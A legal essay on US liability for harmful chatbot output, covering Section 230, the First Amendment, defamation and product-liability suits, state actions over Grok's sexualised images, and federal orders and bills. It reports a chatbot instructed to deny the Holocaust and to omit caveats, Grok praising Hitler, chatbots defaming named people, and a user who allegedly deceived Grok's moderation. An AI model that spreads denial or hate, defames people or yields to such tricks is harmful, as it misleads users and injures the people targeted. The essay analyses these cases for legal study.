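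Liability under discrimination law depends on what a chatbot does to people. An employer breaks the law if its chatbot rejects applicants with Jewish surnames, and might break it by making Jewish staff work with an abusive chatbot. A public chatbot that insults Jews in general does not deny anyone a job or a home.

Defamation law has a similar limit, because a member of a large group usually cannot sue over an insult to the whole group. The Supreme Court upheld an Illinois group-libel law in 1952 and has never formally overruled that decision, but its later cases have left it with little force. In the United States, a Holocaust survivor therefore cannot bring the claim that German courts allow against someone who denies the Holocaust.

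Mel Mermelstein, an Auschwitz survivor, sued a Californian Holocaust denial organisation that had offered $50,000 for proof that the Nazis gassed Jews at Auschwitz but did not pay him. In 1981 the judge accepted the gassings as a fact beyond reasonable dispute, and the organisation later settled for $90,000 and an apology. Mermelstein's success depended on the offer, which gave him a personal claim that most survivors do not have.

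### Section 230 and the author of an instruction

A developer facing a valid claim may invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". In an example from the libertarian magazine Reason, a neo-Nazi group that posts threats on its website may end up in court, but the company hosting the site will not.

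The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. That wording makes it harder for a chatbot's operator to claim protection. In 2008, a federal appeals court held that a flat-sharing website lost its protection for questions about sex and sexual orientation that it required users to answer, but kept it for a box where they could write what they liked. Gab went further by supplying the claim that the Holocaust was exaggerated, so it is at least partly responsible for an answer that repeats the claim.

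Without such an instruction, it is less clear whether the developer is liable. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who write about advertising tools that use AI, argue that a tool is neutral if it works the same way whatever the user wants from it. A second defence is that chatbots only "remix" what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defence should fail if the false claim did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. Grok's false claim that the Auschwitz gas chambers were for disinfection is decades old, so a developer could make the remix argument more plausibly about Holocaust denial than about a crime the chatbot invented. The developer would still have to explain why new sentences composed by its own product are someone else's information.

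Courts deciding whether Section 230 protects a company have so far looked at what its AI did. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes a 2024 ruling that X kept this protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts, and two rulings against Meta over AI that altered or improved advertisements, the second of which was *Bouck v. Meta* (2026). Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content at all.

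X is much better protected from liability for Gab AI's replies than for Grok's, as it is under European law. But unlike European law, Section 230 generally continues to protect a platform that does nothing after receiving a complaint.

### The First Amendment and a developer's own views

The First Amendment works in almost the opposite way, because it protects people who are expressing something. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social networks could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back for further analysis, but the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. The majority added that the government may not interfere merely to correct a selection it considers biased.

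The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether any human being has made an expressive choice if a company's owners tell an AI to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to decide what that means.

Gab's instruction on the Holocaust is an expressive choice by this standard, since a person decided what the chatbot should assert. xAI's instruction to match the tone of a thread is more like the feeds that the majority did not rule on, because it left the message to whoever was posting.

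*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether a chatbot's output is speech. A mother sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with fictional personas, and Google after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case and wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, as the Free Speech Center reports.

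The mother's side argued that protected speech requires intent. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the court that language models lack human intent and generate text statistically. Character Technologies replied that the court did not need to find an intended message, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, later argued that the judge had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new technologies.

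In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman (2025) harshly criticizes the ruling, arguing that strings of words are plainly speech and that the real issue is who is speaking. He also thinks the defendants weakened their case by relying on listeners' rights, perhaps because admitting that they published the output could hurt them in a defamation suit. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court resolved the dispute.

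If the argument from intent had succeeded, Gab would have been harder to restrain than a careless developer, because Gab could have used its system prompt to show that it intended its chatbot's hateful answers, while a careless developer could have shown no such intention.

### How the two shields fit together

| Situation | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| X carries a denial by Gab AI | Strong | Protects X's choice to carry or remove it |
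| Gab instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust | Weak | Strong |
| Grok turns hateful because xAI told it to match a thread | Probably weak | Uncertain, since xAI disowns the message |
| A chatbot distorts history by mistake | Disputed | Uncertain for the company, though users may have a right to receive the answer |

Two appeal courts have considered the conflict between Section 230 and First Amendment protection, both in cases about recommendation software. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal court reasoned from *Moody* that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, they are not information from somebody else, and it refused TikTok full protection under Section 230. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), which arose from the 2022 Buffalo shooting, a New York court held that Section 230 did cover the recommendations. It added that the First Amendment would protect them if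 they were the platforms' own speech, so the platforms would win either way.

The New York court's reasoning mostly favours the developer in cases of Holocaust denial. A developer that loses Section 230 protection by writing a chatbot's instructions is worse off only if someone has an otherwise valid claim against it. Denial is usually lawful, so Gab gives up very little by admitting that it wrote the message. If its chatbot instead defamed a particular survivor, the loss of Section 230 protection could decide the case, and the First Amendment would not protect a defamatory statement made with the required degree of fault.

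xAI has used the First Amendment to attack regulation as well. On 9 April 2026 it sued to block Colorado's AI Act, a law on algorithmic discrimination due to take effect that June. Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026) quotes its claim that the law would "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". A company may object to such a law and still call a particular output a malfunction. But the more firmly xAI maintains that Grok's answers are its own expression, the harder it becomes to present the posts praising Hitler as nothing more than a bug.

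### The congressional briefing

Three lawyers discussed these questions in a briefing for congressional staff on 22 September 2026, transcribed by NetCaucus (2026). None of them thought a chatbot itself has rights.

Corbin Barthold spoke for NetChoice, the trade association that brought the *Moody* case. He compared a language model to a video camera, since both are tools of speech, and began with the user's rights. He argued that living readers have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle himself has no First Amendment rights. People also have a right to use tools for speech, he said, which is why a state cannot evade press freedom by taxing a newspaper's ink. He then turned to the companies, and he regards their choices about training data, humour and a model's willingness to contradict users as expressive.

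Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center rejected both extremes. She said that some of what developers do is expressive but much of it is not, and that it is hard to tell which is which. She also warned that people in government will want to control the information and viewpoints that chatbots provide. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, largely agreed with Barthold about users and developers but stressed that First Amendment rights have always had limits. She asked whether the company that made the chatbot, the one that deployed it, or a third that supplied its safety policies should answer for harm.

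Iorio's distinction is the most useful for hateful output. Deciding to make a chatbot deny the Holocaust is expressive, but letting one employee edit the prompt without review, or leaving retired instructions in the code, is not. A law that required sensible controls over such changes would be more likely to survive a court challenge than one that banned the resulting opinions, though a company might still object if the controls depended on which opinions were harmful.

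### Defamation and the proof of intent

Defamation cases have examined developers' knowledge most closely. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, Walters, a radio host, sued because ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won in May 2025, and *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) describes the grounds. The journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the answer. OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors, so Walters could show neither negligence nor actual malice (knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is). Walters also conceded that he had suffered no damage.

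The court also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply for releasing a product it knew would sometimes make mistakes, since that would amount to liability without fault. Goldman calls the case so weak that it offers only limited lessons, and he notes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts judge it.

In a later case, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 outputs from August to October 2025 that falsely accused him of crimes including rape. He also alleged that an earlier Google chatbot had linked him to a white supremacist, and that a Google chatbot had generated text admitting to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). She wrote that if the chatbot's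 description of its own design was accurate, Google would have acted deliberately as well as recklessly.

The judge did not find that the "admission" was accurate. Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether a claim is possible, and she expressly left the circumstances of the admission for later investigation. The admission is no better evidence than Grok's story about a "rogue employee". Google says that manipulative prompts produced it.

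Starbuck's letters to Google are a better basis for his case. Google's legal department received them on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. Adams did not know what the letters contained, but if they identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have corrected them, Google's failure to act would help show actual malice. Starbuck must eventually prove the state of mind of the individuals responsible by clear and convincing evidence. To do that, he can now seek internal documents through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial.

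Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge put off the novel questions. Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion and assumed for the moment that an AI's output can be defamatory.

Under these rules, a Holocaust survivor might win a defamation case if a chatbot with Gab's instructions named her and told a stranger that she had invented her family's murder at Auschwitz. The statement would be false, damaging and about one person. As a private individual, she would usually need to prove only negligence to recover for actual damage. Gab could point to a general warning on its website, as OpenAI did, but it would struggle to argue that readers should have expected errors when it had banned caveats from the chatbot's answers.

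If she were a public figure, the company's sincerity could matter, because actual malice depends on what the responsible people believed. A committed denier might claim to have believed the lie, but courts can infer recklessness when a story is so improbable that only a reckless person would circulate it. Denial of a genocide that the perpetrators documented should meet that standard.

### Product liability

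A product liability claim treats the chatbot as a defective product, which avoids the argument over belief. Some forms of the claim do not require the injured person to prove carelessness. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that suits over a system's design and foreseeable risks have often gone forward without any discussion of Section 230.

American courts have been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled against two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia's advice. It held that the book's paper and binding were a product but its information was not. Judge Conway drew a similar line in *Garcia*, treating Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

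Goldman thinks this line between defects and ideas is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. Gab's chatbot supports his point, since its system prompt is part of the design but is objectionable because of the idea it expresses. A court that followed Conway would probably classify the prompt as an idea and dismiss the claim, although it might treat a missing age check on the same site as a defect.

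Another obstacle is that product liability mainly compensates physical harm and property damage. The claim would be stronger if someone attacked a synagogue after reading a chatbot's antisemitic output, but the victim would have to show that the output helped cause the attack. A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University may clarify that problem. A victim's widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting. OpenAI answers that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

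In *Garcia*, Conway also let the mother argue that Google was liable as a component manufacturer, because it had allegedly built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. Goldman fears that such reasoning could expose any company that supplies a model for others to build on to liability. But Google was allegedly much more involved than a company that only publishes weights for anyone to download, so we can infer little from the ruling about the unnamed maker of Gab's model.

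### Consumer protection and the suits over Grok's images

States can also sue a company for deceiving its customers. Virginia and Oregon did so on 23 November 2026 over Grok's sexualised images of women and, according to researchers, apparently of children. The suits show how a state can use a chatbot's instructions as evidence of a design choice, though they do not concern hate speech.

Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that Virginia quotes Grok's published system prompt. The prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that certain youthful terms did not necessarily mean a person was underage, and it put few limits on sexual content. Virginia adds that xAI declined to use safeguards that other major developers had built in, and that it advertised a "spicy mode". The state concludes that weak safeguards were "not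 a failure but a feature". Attorneys general from many states had used almost the same words in a January letter described by the Washington State Attorney General.

The prompt is good evidence that somebody at xAI considered these requests and chose a permissive response, but weaker evidence of what caused the images. A developer might tell a model to assume good intent because the model refuses too many innocent requests, and the images might have appeared without that line. Virginia could strengthen its case by obtaining xAI's internal tests or by testing the model with the line removed.

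Virginia's rhetoric is broader, but its legal claim is that the companies misrepresented their safeguards, including in January 2026, when X announced changes to stop people editing images of real people. The state says users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. It wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, the surrender of profits and an order against further violations. Baltimore had brought a similar case in March under its own consumer protection law. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) seeks civil penalties and an injunction.

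xAI, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It also said that it suspends accounts, reports users to the police and wants offenders prosecuted. The states' evidence challenges the account of misuse, because a user who only asks for what the instructions permit has not defeated a safeguard.

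A state that tried this against hateful output would have a harder time. Sexual images of children are illegal, as are many intimate images made without consent, but Grok's praise of Hitler was lawful. The state would need to show that the developer made a false promise to consumers. Gab's description of Arya as "unbiased" might qualify, because Gab had written a list of opinions for the chatbot, but a court might dismiss the word as ordinary sales talk. A specific promise, such as one that every answer about history relies on academic sources, would be easier to disprove. Also, the people demeaned by the output are often not the customers who were deceived.

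Outsiders have learned a good deal from the prompts that xAI publishes, but other companies may prefer to keep theirs secret if the main legal consequence of publishing is that states quote the text in lawsuits. A duty to preserve prompts and hand them over in litigation would reduce the advantage of secrecy.

### xAI's suit against a user

In July 2026, four months before the states sued, xAI sued a South Carolina man who it says used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. He was already under arrest on charges of sexually exploiting minors. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over what the company's own system produced. xAI claims that he broke its terms of service and seeks damages and a permanent ban. According to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux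 avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026), it accuses him of opening several accounts under false identities and writing requests designed to deceive Grok's moderation.

If that is true, he bears heavy responsibility, but it would not clear xAI. A user can be guilty of making an illegal image while the company is liable for making it too easy. His alleged tricks are also no defense to complaints about users who didn't need tricks.

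xAI's terms of service affect the claims against it as well. Four people are suing in California over sexualised images that they say Grok made of them. The company wanted the case moved to Texas because X's terms send disputes there, and the plaintiffs answered that it had not shown they agreed to those terms. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that one of them is not alleged to use X at all. The judge refused to move or pause the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The same argument could arise over hateful posts, whose targets may never have opened an account.

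### The federal order on "woke AI"

The federal government has more freedom when it buys a chatbot than when it regulates one. On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok praised Hitler, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

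The second principle bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The rule therefore covers a hidden instruction to make such judgments, but not bias that a model absorbs from its training text without anyone choosing it. The order's example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when it generated images.

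The White House budget office issued guidance on 11 December 2025 that requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or system, materials that help people use it properly, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. If an agency needs more, it can ask about system prompts, training, content filters, tests for bias, and changes a reseller made. It should avoid demanding model weights or similarly sensitive technical data. Under the order, a vendor that breaks the contract and does not correct the problem may have to pay to remove its system.

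Gab's 2024 instructions would fail both principles because they made the chatbot state a historical falsehood and hid this from users. Disclosing the instructions might satisfy the neutrality principle but not the truth principle, which is the right result. A Chinese model that denies the army killed protesters in 1989 should also fail. Grok is more contentious. Advocacy groups led by Public Citizen argued in August 2025 that it did not meet the order's standards, but the government agreed the next month to make it available to federal agencies.

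Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, object that the order imposes a viewpoint while claiming to remove one. The order lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts it associates with DEI, though scholars study both as questions of fact, and it lists no conservative equivalent. A company that wants federal contracts may adjust the model it sells to everyone, since separate versions cost money. In *AI & the First Amendment*, a presentation for Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) says that the First Amendment protects developers and prohibits compelled speech.

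The government answers that it is only choosing what to buy, and the order itself states that the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. An agency can insist that a chatbot for its own staff get history right. But in 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups that received money to fight AIDS to adopt its position on prostitution as their own. By that reasoning, a contract may set the behaviour of the product that an agency buys, but a demand that extended to the vendor's public chatbot would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. The critics' objection is therefore strongest against informal pressure, which may never appear in a contract.

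The order gives people whom a chatbot demeans no right to sue, and a company that sells nothing to the government can ignore it.

### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products by statute. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue a developer over a defective design or a failure to warn. The bill would treat an operator as a developer if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it, which could cover an operator that turned an ordinary model into a denialist one. Its definition of harm includes psychological distress. A court would still have to decide whether the First Amendment allows damages for distress caused by a lawful opinion. In a 2011 case about hateful pickets near a soldier's funeral, the Supreme Court held that it did not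 allow them.

An earlier bill by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have removed Section 230 protection from generative AI, but it failed in the Senate in 2023. The bill would have settled the dispute over remixing and neutral tools, but it would not have made any hateful statement unlawful.

Newer proposals focus on children or the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a federal duty of care that would require chatbot companies to test for foreseeable harm to minors and publish the results. Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 strengthens the paper's argument for prevention, because a right to compensation is worth little against a company that has no money. A bill described in Rep. Harriet Hageman's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026) would let citizens sue federal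 employees who use AI to violate their freedom of speech, but it would not apply to a private developer that wrote denial into its chatbot.
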